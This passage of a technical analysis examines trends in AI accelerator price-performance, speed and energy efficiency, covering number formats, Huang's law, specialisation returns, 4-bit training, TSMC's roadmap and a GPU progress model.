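| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs at retail prices, 2015–2020 | 16-bit multiply-add | 67% (56–78%) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | Ordinary 32-bit | 33% (29–36%) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | Ordinary 32-bit | 40% (25–57%) |
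| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 accelerators, 2010–2023 | Ordinary 32-bit | 39% (27–54%) |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs | Peak speed | About 30% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips since the early 2010s | Peak speed | About 32% |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Data-centre GPUs | 16-bit, matrix units | 43% |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Data-centre GPUs | Shortest format | 69% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | TPP | 49% (36–66%) |

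The lowest estimate in the table has the narrowest interval, which doesn't overlap with any of the others. A narrow interval from resampling therefore gives little assurance that another reasonable analyst would get a similar answer.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the trend differ partly in whether they track the chips companies released or the chips people bought. A line fitted to released chips weights Google's TPU v6e and Nvidia's GB300 equally, although buyers spent about twenty times as much on the GB300 in the last quarter of 2025. The choice of chips matters even without sales data, which is presumably why Del Sozzo and colleagues report separate trends for each year's top Nvidia GPUs and for all of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs.

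An average weighted by purchases also reflects changes unrelated to chip design. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, had less than a third of the H100's price-performance. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025 but only $0.2 billion in the third, after the US extended its export controls to the chip in April. Between those two quarters, average price-performance rose by about 42%. Without the H20 it would have risen by about 30%, so the change in trade policy accounts for a noticeable part of what looks like faster hardware progress.

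Number formats also have a large effect, as shown by the gap between 43% and 69% for the same GPUs. But they probably don't explain why the purchase series grows faster than most per-chip trends. That series uses TPP, so its 49% already excludes most of the gain from shorter numbers.

Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference, raising the purchase series' growth rate from 45% to 49% a year. The rate rises because a dollar spent in 2023 counts as more than one 2025 dollar, which makes the older chips look more expensive. The choice of price index also matters. Epoch AI now uses consumer prices, while its 2024 estimate used a producer price index for the data industry. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, which draws on the same chip database, also uses consumer prices. The site's researchers debated the choice at length because no index specifically tracks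 the prices of AI goods and services. They settled on consumer prices because they reflect what else the money could have bought. A forecaster whose budget is in ordinary dollars should use the growth rate in ordinary dollars.

The two Epoch AI methods also include different costs. The 2024 estimate included a share of the server, while the purchase series covers only the chip or the module it comes on. If servers and networking make up a growing share of the total cost, price-performance will grow more slowly for complete systems than for bare chips.

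The estimated rate of improvement also depends on the start date. AI Impacts found that the cost of 32-bit computation, at release prices, fell tenfold in 12.5 years when the data began in late 2007, and in 13.5 years when they began in 2011. The effect is larger for AI chips, because only trends that begin before 2017 include the arrival of tensor cores.

### The danger of short windows

The purchase series covers only three years, and growth was uneven. Epoch AI calculates that price-performance rose by just 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The H100 and H200 fell from 70% of spending in the second quarter of 2024 to 1% at the end of 2025, when the GB200 and GB300 made up 79%.

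Fitting the same kind of line to parts of the series shows how much the window matters:

| Quarters in the fit | Growth per year | Improvement if it continued for four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 19% | 2.0× |
| 2024 and 2025 | 83% | 11× |
| All twelve | 49% | 4.9× |

An analyst working at the end of 2024 would have found a rate of 19%, and one who ignored 2023 as out of date would have found 83%. Both rates are well outside the 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

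The interval is probably too narrow for forecasting because neighbouring quarters are not independent. They mostly contain the same chips at the same prices, so the twelve quarters provide little more than one observation of Nvidia's customers moving from one chip generation to the next. The estimated slope depends largely on when in the window that move happened. The move was nearly complete by the end of the series, and average price-performance rose by only about 2.5% between the last two quarters.

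Comparing one generation with the next gives a rough check that doesn't depend on how quickly customers switched. In constant dollars, the GB300 offers about 2.9 times the price-performance of the H100 at its early 2023 price. The chips came out just under three years apart, so this is an improvement of about 44% a year. This suggests that the 49% is not mainly an effect of timing, although a single pair of chips is weak evidence too.

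### Speed per chip and energy efficiency

Speed per chip has grown faster than price-performance over the long run because chips have become more expensive. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 has about 200 times the performance of a P100 from 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high.

The rate again depends on the number format. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found growth of 36% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and a similar trend in 32-bit. Epoch AI has also said that raw operations per second grow by only about 20% a year, with tensor cores and shorter number formats adding to that. It puts growth in machine-learning performance per chip since 2015 at about 60% a year.

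The same two chips can give very different growth rates, depending on the type of arithmetic compared. According to Epoch AI's list of specifications, Nvidia's V100 from June 2017 peaked at 16 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and its Blackwell Ultra from August 2025 peaks at 80 trillion, which is growth of 22% a year. For 16-bit numbers in their tensor cores, the speeds are 120 trillion and 2,500 trillion, or growth of 45% a year. Comparing the V100's 32-bit speed with the Blackwell Ultra's 16-bit tensor-core speed would give about 86% a year.

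Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs doubles every two years in 16-bit arithmetic. The 2023 study of 47 accelerators had found slower improvement in 32-bit arithmetic, with efficiency doubling every 3.0 years (90% interval 2.7 to 3.3 years), or growing 26% a year.

Epoch AI's overview of November 2026 repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29% a year. At 40%, the doubling time would be 2.1 years. The overview also says that Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, which is growth of 32% a year. The 40% rate fits the 2024 analysis, but 30% would be a reasonable lower case. Over four years, the same power supply would support 3.8 times as much computation at 40% and 2.9 times as much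 at 30%.

Computation per dollar and computation per watt have improved at similar rates, so a dollar's worth of AI chips has continued to need roughly the same amount of power. If computation per dollar grew by 49% a year and computation per watt by only 40%, a dollar's worth of chips would need about 6% more power every year, and electricity would gradually become a tighter limit than money.

### How the rates compound

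Current per-chip estimates of price-performance growth run from 30% to 43% a year, excluding the figure based on each chip's shortest number format. A yearly factor of 1.37, or 37% growth, is near the middle of that range. The table compares it with the purchase series, whose central rate is 1.49.

| Yearly factor | Basis | After four years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | Lowest current per-chip estimate | 2.9× | 14× |
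| 1.37 | Middle of the per-chip range | 3.5× | 23× |
| 1.43 | 16-bit per-chip estimate | 4.2× | 36× |
| 1.49 | Purchase series | 4.9× | 54× |
| 1.66 | Top of the purchase series' interval | 7.6× | 159× |

In a forecast for four years ahead, using 1.49 instead of 1.37 raises the answer by 40%. Over ten years it raises it 2.3-fold.

For most training forecasts, the purchase series gives a better starting estimate of how much computation an average dollar buys, because it reflects the chips companies bought. The per-chip trends are safer for the growth rate after that, because they cover several generations of chips, while the purchase series covers only one change of generation. A forecaster can still use 1.49 as a faster growth case, particularly over a few years in which buyers are likely to move to a new generation.

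## Separating the causes of past improvement

Whether price-performance can keep growing by 37% or 49% a year depends on what has caused the growth so far. Some causes, such as denser transistors, can recur with each generation of chips, but others happen only once, such as Nvidia's introduction of matrix units to its GPUs. Nearly every AI chip now has these units, so extrapolating a trend that includes their introduction will overestimate future growth.

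### Splitting a gain into factors

A chip's peak speed is the product of four terms:

**peak speed = silicon area × transistors per unit of area × clock speed × operations per transistor per clock cycle**

The ratio between two chips' speeds is therefore the product of four ratios. The last ratio covers how designers use the transistors, including matrix units, shorter number formats and circuits that skip zeros.

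Nvidia's move from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell is a simple case. In Nvidia's specifications, a Hopper GPU has 80 billion transistors on one die (a single piece of silicon) and peaks at about 2,000 trillion dense FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. A Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors on two dies and peaks at 5,000 trillion. The second die doubles the silicon, and each die holds 1.3 times as many transistors. That makes 2.6 times the transistors for 2.5 times the speed, so each transistor does slightly less 8-bit arithmetic per second than before:

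2 × 1.3 × 0.96 ≈ 2.5

Power limits the other terms in this product, so it is not a separate term. A chip that would overheat has to run at a lower clock speed or leave some transistors idle. An analyst interested in energy can instead multiply watts by operations per joule. Blackwell draws up to 1,200 watts against Hopper's 700, so its gain of 2.5 is also 1.7 times the power multiplied by 1.5 times the efficiency. Either split is correct, but mixing factors from the two will count part of the gain twice or miss part of it.

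### Huang's law

In 2018 Jensen Huang told Nvidia's annual conference that there was "a new law going on". According to *There's a new law going on*, his evidence was that GPUs had sped up simulations of molecules 25-fold in five years, while Moore's law gave tenfold. (Doubling every two years gives less than sixfold.) The magazine IEEE Spectrum then coined the name "Huang's law", which people now use for the thousandfold gain in single-GPU speed over ten years that Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has claimed.

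Dally's chart begins with the K20X, a 2012 GPU that did 3.94 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, and ends with the H100, which did 4,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the chart to the B200, a Blackwell GPU that did 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, about 5,000 times the K20X's speed after 12 years. The first three columns of the table below give Dally's factors, and the last gives the prospects for repeating each one.

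| Factor | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16× | 32× | Once or twice more at most |
| Complex instructions, mainly for matrix units | 12.5× | 12.5× | Hardly |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | Yes, but more slowly |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | Perhaps, mainly for inference |
| Second die | – | 2× | Yes, at extra cost and power |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× | |

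Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum, which makes their contributions easier to compare. On this scale, number formats account for 40% of the thousandfold gain (ln 16 ÷ ln 1,000), complex instructions for 37%, the manufacturing process for 13% and sparsity for 10%.

Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for each instruction the chip prepares, but this gain is nearly used up. In a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said that the energy spent preparing instructions had fallen from 2,000% of the energy for the arithmetic itself to about 11% on current GPUs. Eliminating the remainder would allow only about 11% more arithmetic for the same energy.

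Sparsity mostly helps inference. Nvidia's chips get the factor of two by skipping two of every four stored numbers, and developers usually learn which numbers they can drop only after training (StatNano, 2023). Some of the number-format gain also applied only to inference at first, because developers used 8-bit integers, and later 4-bit numbers, to run models they had trained at higher precision. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), Nvidia's own account, therefore describes the thousandfold gain as a gain in inference.

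The gain for training is smaller. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 16-bit numbers, for which the H100's dense peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 250 times the K20X's speed. The H100's dense 8-bit peak is about 500 times the K20X's speed, and the B200's is about 1,270 times, a quarter of the headline figure. But even a 250-fold gain in ten years is growth of 74% a year per chip, so the law isn't only an artefact of inference.

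The individual factors are less certain than the total. The Next Platform splits the same thousandfold gain into 2.5 for the manufacturing process and clock speed, 4 for precision and 100 for architecture. Dally's factor for number formats is four times as large because the energy a multiplication takes rises with the square of the number of bits, so a quarter of the bits takes a sixteenth of the energy. The Next Platform counts only the reduction in bits under precision and includes the other factor of four in architecture, along with complex instructions and sparsity (4 × 12.5 × 2 = 100). It's hard to see what measurement could settle which split is right, because smaller multipliers speed up a chip only if designers fit more of them in and find an efficient way to keep them supplied with work, and those design changes are worth less without the smaller multipliers.

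Dally's list also omits the increase in power. The 2024 slides give a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency alongside the 5,000-fold gain in speed, which implies that a B200 draws four times as much power as a K20X. The second die can account for one doubling, but nothing in the list accounts for the other, so some of the gain that Dally assigns to formats or instructions probably came from running more power through each die.

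### How the baseline changes the answer

Epoch AI's estimate that raw operations per second grow 20% a year, before counting tensor cores and shorter number formats, implies a different split. That growth compounds to 6.2-fold over ten years, which would leave a factor of about 160 from Dally's thousand for everything else. In one informal estimate from a discussion among forecasters, transistors account for even more of the gain. With number format and sparsity held constant, that estimate puts growth in speed per unit of chip area at about 35% a year. Transistor density contributes a factor of about 1.25 a year and chip design only about 1.1.

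Dally, however, attributes only a factor of 3 in the 5,000-fold improvement to the manufacturing process, or under 10% a year. The estimates differ mostly because they use different baselines.

The estimates differ partly in what they count as a gain from manufacturing. Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016) lists 7.1 billion transistors on 551 square millimetres for a GPU of the K20X's generation, or 13 million per square millimetre. Blackwell has about 130 million per square millimetre, if each of its dies measures 800 square millimetres. Density rose about tenfold in 12 years, or 21% a year, which is close to the informal estimate. Dally's factor is only three because it measures the process by performance per watt, and energy per operation fell much less than transistor area. Designers could fit about ten times as much circuitry in the same area, but they didn't have enough power to run all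 of it as they had before.

Estimates also depend on the start date. The slower of two versions of Nvidia's P100 from 2016 had a 16-bit peak of 18.7 trillion FLOP/s. A year later the V100, the first GPU with tensor cores, reached 120 trillion. From the V100 to the Blackwell Ultra of 2025, 16-bit speed grew by 45% a year, compared with 71% a year if measured from the P100. An analyst who starts in 2017 will find that chip design contributed little, because the V100 already included the biggest design change.

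The choice between peak speed and running time makes an even larger difference. *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of older manufacturing processes, models what happens when a designer moves the same chip design from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one. The arithmetic circuits become 6.7 times as dense and 2.2 times as fast, for a 14.5-fold gain in peak speed. But the article assumes that memory bandwidth stays the same. For a typical language model, with 64% of running time limited by arithmetic, 26% by memory bandwidth and 10% by delays, the gain in actual speed is:

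1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9

The 2.6 is the square root of the gain in density, a rough estimate of how much extra circuitry shortens delays. The article's model predicted the gain from the V100 to its successor, the A100, on six real workloads, and was fairly accurate for most of them. For one language model, it predicted a 2.3-fold gain, against a measured 2.1. The article's figure of 2.9 is consistent with the 14.5, but a forecaster who combines peak speeds with utilisation needs the 14.5, because lower utilisation already reflects the time lost to memory.

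The most useful baseline for forecasting training compute holds the number format constant and starts after 2017. This excludes the two largest one-time gains, so the remaining trend is closer to the likely gain from the next generation of chips.

### The accelerator wall

A more general way to separate design from transistors comes from Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*. They define a chip's specialisation return as:

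**specialisation return = gain in performance ÷ gain expected from the physical chip**

The expected gain comes from a model that Fuchs and Wentzlaff fitted to the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. It uses a chip's manufacturing process, area or transistor count, clock speed and power limit to estimate how much faster the chip should be if its designers used the hardware no better than before. In the model, a large 5-nanometre chip has about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45-nanometre one if power is unlimited, but only about 300 times if power is limited to 800 watts.

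Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied this method to four kinds of chip:

| Chips and task | Gain in performance | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Custom chips for mining Bitcoin | 510× per unit of area | 1.7× |
| Custom chips for decoding video | 64× | Below 1 for the fastest chips |
| GPUs running video games | 4–6× in six years | About 0.95–1.4× |
| FPGAs running image-recognition networks | 9× and 24× for two networks | Up to 6× |

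Bitcoin mining is the clearest example of this pattern. Custom mining chips eventually delivered about 600,000 times the performance per unit of area of an ordinary CPU, and most of the gain from specialisation came from the switch to a new type of chip. After that switch, designers improved the chips mainly by adopting newer manufacturing processes. The pattern also holds for games over a longer period, since Nvidia's 2016 GPUs had roughly the same specialisation return as its GPUs from four process generations earlier.

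The exception was neural networks on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits a developer can rearrange after manufacture. Researchers were still finding better ways to lay out the calculations, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected those gains to level off too, because there are a limited number of ways to map a fixed task onto a fixed number of transistors. They called the resulting limit the accelerator wall. They estimated that, once transistors stopped shrinking, GPUs could become only 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast at games, and FPGAs 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast at image recognition.

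Those numbers are of little use for forecasting AI chips today. Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last manufacturing process, but chipmakers have since moved to smaller ones. The paper's evidence on AI also covered only four years of FPGA designs.

The general pattern has held up better. Tensor cores brought a large jump in speed in 2017, much as the first custom chips did for Bitcoin, and speed in a fixed number format has since tended to grow in line with transistor count. A crude measure of the return from specialisation divides the increase in speed by the increase in transistor count, leaving out clock speed and power, which the full method includes. From Hopper to Blackwell, this return was 0.96 in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell Ultra and 1.6 times its 16-bit speed, so its return is 1.0.

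In shorter number formats, the return is still well above one. Rubin's 8-bit speed is 3.5 times Blackwell Ultra's, a return of about 2.2. Blackwell Ultra has 2.6 times as many transistors as Hopper, and its 4-bit speed is 7.5 times Hopper's 8-bit speed, a return of 2.9. AI chip designers have so far got around the wall by changing the calculation. Bitcoin miners can't do this because, as SIGARCH notes, they all have to compute the same fixed function.

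### Worked example: from the P100 to the GB300

Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300 (2025), which uses the Blackwell Ultra GPU, has about 200 times the TPP of its P100 (2016) at 5.5 times the price, or 37 times the TPP per dollar.

Epoch AI must have compared the GB300's 4-bit speed with the slower P100's 16-bit speed, because only that pair gives a TPP ratio of 200. According to the data sheets, the slower P100 has a TPP of 18.7 × 16 ≈ 299. The GB300's dense peaks are 5,000 trillion FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, which give TPPs of 40,000 and 60,000. With the faster P100, which Nvidia (2016) rates at 21.2 trillion FLOP/s, the 4-bit figure would give a ratio of 177.

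Transistor counts, die areas and clock speeds allow a finer split of the improvement. Nvidia describes the GB300's dies as the largest that chipmaking equipment can print in one piece, and the calculation assumes that each is 800 square millimetres. If all the GB300's arithmetic units are active, their number and the chip's 32-bit speed imply a clock speed of about 1.95 GHz.

| Factor | P100 | GB300 | Ratio |
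|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 610 mm² | About 1,600 mm² | 2.6 |
| Transistors per mm² | 25 million | 130 million | 5.2 |
| Clock speed | 1.3 GHz | About 1.95 GHz | 1.5 |
| Matrix units and other design changes | | | 6.6 |
| Extra 4-bit speed | | | 1.5 |
| Product (TPP) | 299 | 60,000 | About 200 |

The first three rows describe the physical chip and multiply to about 20. The 6.6 is the gain in 8-bit TPP divided by that 20, so any error in the other rows affects it too. It's still far above the specialisation returns for games, and much of it dates from the arrival of tensor cores in 2017. Sparsity contributes nothing because all the speeds are for dense operations.

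Larger chips do little for price-performance unless they save money elsewhere, because a developer in 2016 could have had 2.6 times the silicon by buying more P100s. The GB300 draws up to 1,400 watts, 5.6 times as much as the slower version of the P100. Its performance per watt is therefore about 36 times as high, almost the same as the gain per dollar.

The last factor is included because the GB300 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, whereas TPP would stay the same if it were only twice as fast. Nvidia achieved the larger speedup partly by removing other circuitry. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, the chip performs 300 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, down from 4,500 trillion on the previous Blackwell.

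A developer who trains in 8-bit numbers gets none of that extra speed. For them, the gain from the P100 to the GB300 is about 134-fold in TPP and 24-fold per dollar, rather than 200-fold and 37-fold. Price-performance grew about 42% a year over the nine years, rather than 48%. By this measure, the GB300 is worse value than the earlier GB200, which has the same 8-bit peak. Dividing the GB300's price-performance relative to an H100, 2.33, by 1.5 to remove the extra speed gives 1.55, below the GB200's 1.76.

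This also affects the purchase series, since the GB300 made up more than half of spending by the end of 2025. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed, with everything else unchanged, lowers the fitted growth rate from 49% a year to about 40%. The lower rate is within the range of the per-chip trends, and the difference is a good reason not to use 49% for training forecasts unless the forecaster expects developers to train in 4-bit numbers.

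### Shorter numbers and 4-bit training

Multiplying shorter numbers takes much less energy and circuitry. In Dally's figures for an old manufacturing process, multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 picojoules and 282 square micrometres of silicon, compared with 3.1 picojoules and 3,495 square micrometres for two 32-bit integers. A quarter of the bits therefore needs about a fifteenth of the energy and a twelfth of the area. Whole chips gain less, usually doubling in speed each time the number of bits is halved, because the energy and area needed for additions and data transfers don't fall as fast.

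Keeping enough precision is difficult because four bits can represent only 16 different values, and the numbers in a neural network vary widely in size. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, therefore divides the numbers into blocks of 16. Each block has an 8-bit factor that scales the available values to suit the numbers in it, and a further 32-bit factor applies to the whole grid of numbers. The block factors add half a bit per number (8 ÷ 16), so NVFP4 uses about 4.5 bits per number. This is why Nvidia reports a memory saving of about 1.8 times over 8-bit numbers, rather than 2 times.

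For inference, Nvidia says the accuracy is often within 1% of what 8-bit numbers achieve. Training is harder, because it makes many tiny corrections to the stored numbers, and coarse rounding can wipe out those corrections or push them all in one direction. In September 2025 Nvidia researchers reported training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, doing most of the matrix multiplication in NVFP4. They kept the most sensitive layers at higher precision, and rounded some numbers up or down at random so that the errors would tend to cancel. The model's accuracy was close to that of a model trained in 8-bit numbers. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was also using the format to train the two larger models in its Nemotron 3 family.

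These results make 4-bit training a realistic prospect, but the 12-billion-parameter run was small. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, it took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/6,000 of the compute in the earlier example of a $10 billion Rubin cluster running for 100 days. Small rounding errors might matter more in the larger run, or the same techniques might work just as well.

If 4-bit training works for the largest models, the benefit will be smaller than the increase in peak speed. On a GB300, matrix multiplication could run up to three times as fast as with 8-bit numbers. If this multiplication takes 61% of training time, as Ivanov and colleagues measured for a transformer layer on older chips, the whole run would be only 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.39 + 0.61 ÷ 3)). Layers that stay at higher precision would reduce the gain further.

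Epoch AI concludes that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, and that number formats have little or no room to shrink below today's 8 or 4 bits. A 2-bit number has only four possible values, and with NVFP4's block factors it would still take up 2.5 bits. Better formats can make 4-bit numbers more accurate, though not smaller. For example, spacing their values logarithmically lowers the largest rounding error from 13% to 9% in Dally's comparison. This may help more developers move to 4-bit training.

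Nvidia's GPUs went from 32-bit to 4-bit arithmetic in three halvings over the 12 years from the K20X to the B200. Three more would leave half a bit per number, so the 69% annual growth in price-performance that comes from counting each GPU's shortest format cannot continue for another decade, even if transistors keep improving. Whether the 43% rate for the same GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic can continue depends on how much further transistors can shrink and how much more performance designers can get from each one, not on further halvings.

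## How much further smaller transistors and faster memory can go

Better manufacturing improves all digital chips, including those not specialised for AI. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most AI chips and has published its plans up to 2029. For the 2030s, forecasters have to rely mainly on estimates of physical limits.

Each generation of chip manufacturing is called a process node. Node names such as "2-nanometre" once roughly matched the size of a transistor but no longer describe any real dimension. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the distance between neighbouring transistors' gates at about 48 nanometres on a 3-nanometre process. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all digital chips.) Transistors are still far larger than atoms, so a forecast depends on how quickly and cheaply engineers can shrink them.

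### What still makes transistors denser

A transistor's gate is an electrode that switches the current in a silicon channel on and off. As the channel shrinks, the gate controls it less well and more current leaks through. In the 2010s chipmakers therefore replaced flat transistors with FinFETs, in which the channel is an upright fin with the gate around three sides. TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2, instead uses a stack of thin horizontal sheets, with the gate surrounding each one. These nanosheet transistors leak less, so engineers can make them smaller or run them at a lower voltage. Chipmakers are also working on stacking the two types of transistor in a logic circuit on top of each other, which would save area without shrinking either.

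Chipmakers can also deliver power from the back of the chip. Power and signals normally share the layers of wiring above the transistors. Moving the power lines to the back leaves more room for signals and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. TSMC's first process with this feature, A16, was due in late 2026, but the company's latest roadmap shows it in 2027, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026). The feature adds cost, and A14, due in 2028, does not include it.

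Lithography machines print circuit patterns with light, and the newest type, called High NA, can draw finer lines. Each one costs about $400 million, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Rejects High-NA EUV Investment Concerns, Confirms Purchase for R&D Use* (2026), and TSMC has kept them out of mass production because of the price. TSMC intends to start using them in volume in 2030 (ASML and TSMC, 2026). With today's masks (the templates for the pattern), a High NA machine prints only half the usual area per exposure, so a die as large as Nvidia's needs two exposures joined together. Larger masks would remove that problem, but TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines, don't expect them in production until 2033.

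Manufacturers can also put more silicon into each package. Package size is measured in reticles. A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, or roughly one Nvidia die. TSMC (2026) now makes 5.5-reticle packages. It plans a 14-reticle package with about ten large compute dies for 2028, and plans to stack A14 chips directly on top of each other in 2029. Like larger chips, these packages will raise speed much more than speed per dollar, and stacked chips are harder to cool. The dates may also slip. TSMC (2025) planned to produce a wafer-sized package in 2027, but the company now expects to do so in 2029.

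### TSMC's roadmap and the cost of a transistor

The table gives TSMC's claims for each process compared with an earlier one, mostly from its *Optimized for Mobile and AI* and *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A designer can take the extra speed or the power saving shown in the last two columns, but not both in full.

| Processes compared | Density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed |
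|---|---|---|---|
| N7 against N16 | 3× (logic) | Up to 30% higher | 55% lower |
| N3E against N5 | 1.6× (logic) | About 20% higher | Over 30% lower |
| N2P against N3E | 1.2× (logic), 1.15× (whole chip) | 18% higher | 36% lower |
| A16 (2027) against N2P | Up to 1.10× (whole chip) | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower |
| A14 (2028) against N2 | Nearly 1.2× (whole chip) | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower |
| A13 (2029) against A14 | 1.06× (whole chip) | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |

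Comparing the first row with the rest slightly exaggerates the slowdown, because a short-lived 10-nanometre process came between N16 and N7. Even so, density is clearly growing more slowly. N2 entered volume production at the end of 2025, so a 1.2-fold gain by 2028 is about 6% a year, compared with 21% a year over the 12 years to Nvidia's Blackwell.

Gains in power efficiency have slowed less. Cutting power by 25–30% at the same speed allows 1.33 to 1.43 times as many operations per watt, or 10–13% more each year. If the designer chooses higher speed instead of lower power, speed per unit of area grows at a similar rate, by a factor of 1.32 to 1.38 over three years (1.2 × 1.10 to 1.2 × 1.15), but the chip draws about 20% more power per unit of area.

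Cost per transistor has probably stopped falling. TSMC doesn't publish prices for wafers, the discs of silicon on which it makes chips, so the available figures come from the press. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives $18,000 to $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer and about $30,000 for N2, and says TSMC may charge up to $45,000 for A16. If an N2 wafer costs 1.5 to 1.67 times as much as a 3-nanometre wafer and holds 1.15 times as many transistors, each transistor costs 30–45% more than on a 3-nanometre wafer. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) also finds that cost per transistor stayed roughly flat for years and then rises at N2 and A16.

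Higher profit doesn't seem to explain the increase. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports that TSMC's gross margin fell in the third quarter because it was shipping more 2-nanometre chips. Some of the extra cost may be temporary, as new processes are usually expensive at first. But prices for older processes are also going up by 5–10% from 2027, according to MacRumors' *Apple Chipmaker TSMC Plans Price Hikes of Up to 10% in 2027* (2026).

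More expensive transistors would do little to slow improvements in the price-performance of AI chips at today's prices, because the dies are a small part of the price. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of 800 square millimetres, so at $20,000 a wafer, the two dies in a large GPU cost about $670. At $30,000 a wafer they cost $1,000, or $2,000 if half the dies are defective. These costs are at most about 2% of the $100,000 estimated earlier for a Rubin GPU with its share of the system. They would matter more if competition forced designers to cut their profit margins.

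### A model in which GPU progress stops

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also tried to forecast when smaller transistors will stop making GPUs faster. Their model, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They began with 21 features that might explain a GPU's speed and dropped those with a weak link to speed, no steady trend over time or no plausible causal role. Six features remained. A statistical test that penalises complicated models favoured using just two of them, the number of cores and the process size:

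**log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nanometres)**

In this equation, doubling the number of cores makes a GPU 1.89 times as fast, and halving the process size makes it 1.32 times as fast. Together the two features account for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of speed.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu extended both trends, with the number of cores doubling every 2.7 years and process size halving every 4.8 years, and set a limit on each. They took 0.7 nanometres as the hard limit on size, because researchers had built a prototype transistor with a fin that thin and a silicon atom isn't much smaller. Heat or leakage could stop progress sooner, so they drew the actual limit from a distribution with a median of about 1.5 nanometres. The second limit was the number of transistors that a core needs, because once transistors stop shrinking, a chip of the same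 size can gain cores only by using fewer transistors for each. The lowest number in the data was 600,000 per core, and GPUs for machine learning had at least about 2.4 million.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the model 1,000 times with different limits and trend lines. In the median run, progress slowed in 2030, when transistors reached their minimum size, and stopped in 2033, when cores reached theirs. In most runs, progress ended between 2027 and 2035, with a top speed of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

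The equation still works fairly well. For Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which has 20,480 cores on a 4-nanometre process, the equation gives 61 trillion FLOP/s, and the actual figure is 80 trillion. The forecast has done worse, because Rubin already reaches 130 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, within the range forecast as the limit, and transistors are still shrinking.

The model leaves out matrix units, which is its biggest problem for forecasting AI training. Rubin's matrix units do 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, four times the top of the predicted range. Matrix units also undermine the model's second stage, which assumes that designers will use fewer transistors per core. The number rose from about 4.7 million in the H100 to about 10 million in the Blackwell Ultra, because Nvidia used many of the added transistors for matrix units and memory.

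Process size is also a poor measure of transistor size, and density would have been a better variable. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu accept that the term is "made-up", but reply that it had closely followed the smallest real dimension of a transistor. That reply is weaker now. A14 is a 1.4-nanometre process by name, so under the model it would roughly reach the limit in 2028, even though its gates will still be tens of nanometres apart. The names also exaggerate progress. Going from 2 to 1.4 nanometres ought to double the density (2² ÷ 1.4² ≈ 2.0), but TSMC claims only a 1.2-fold increase.

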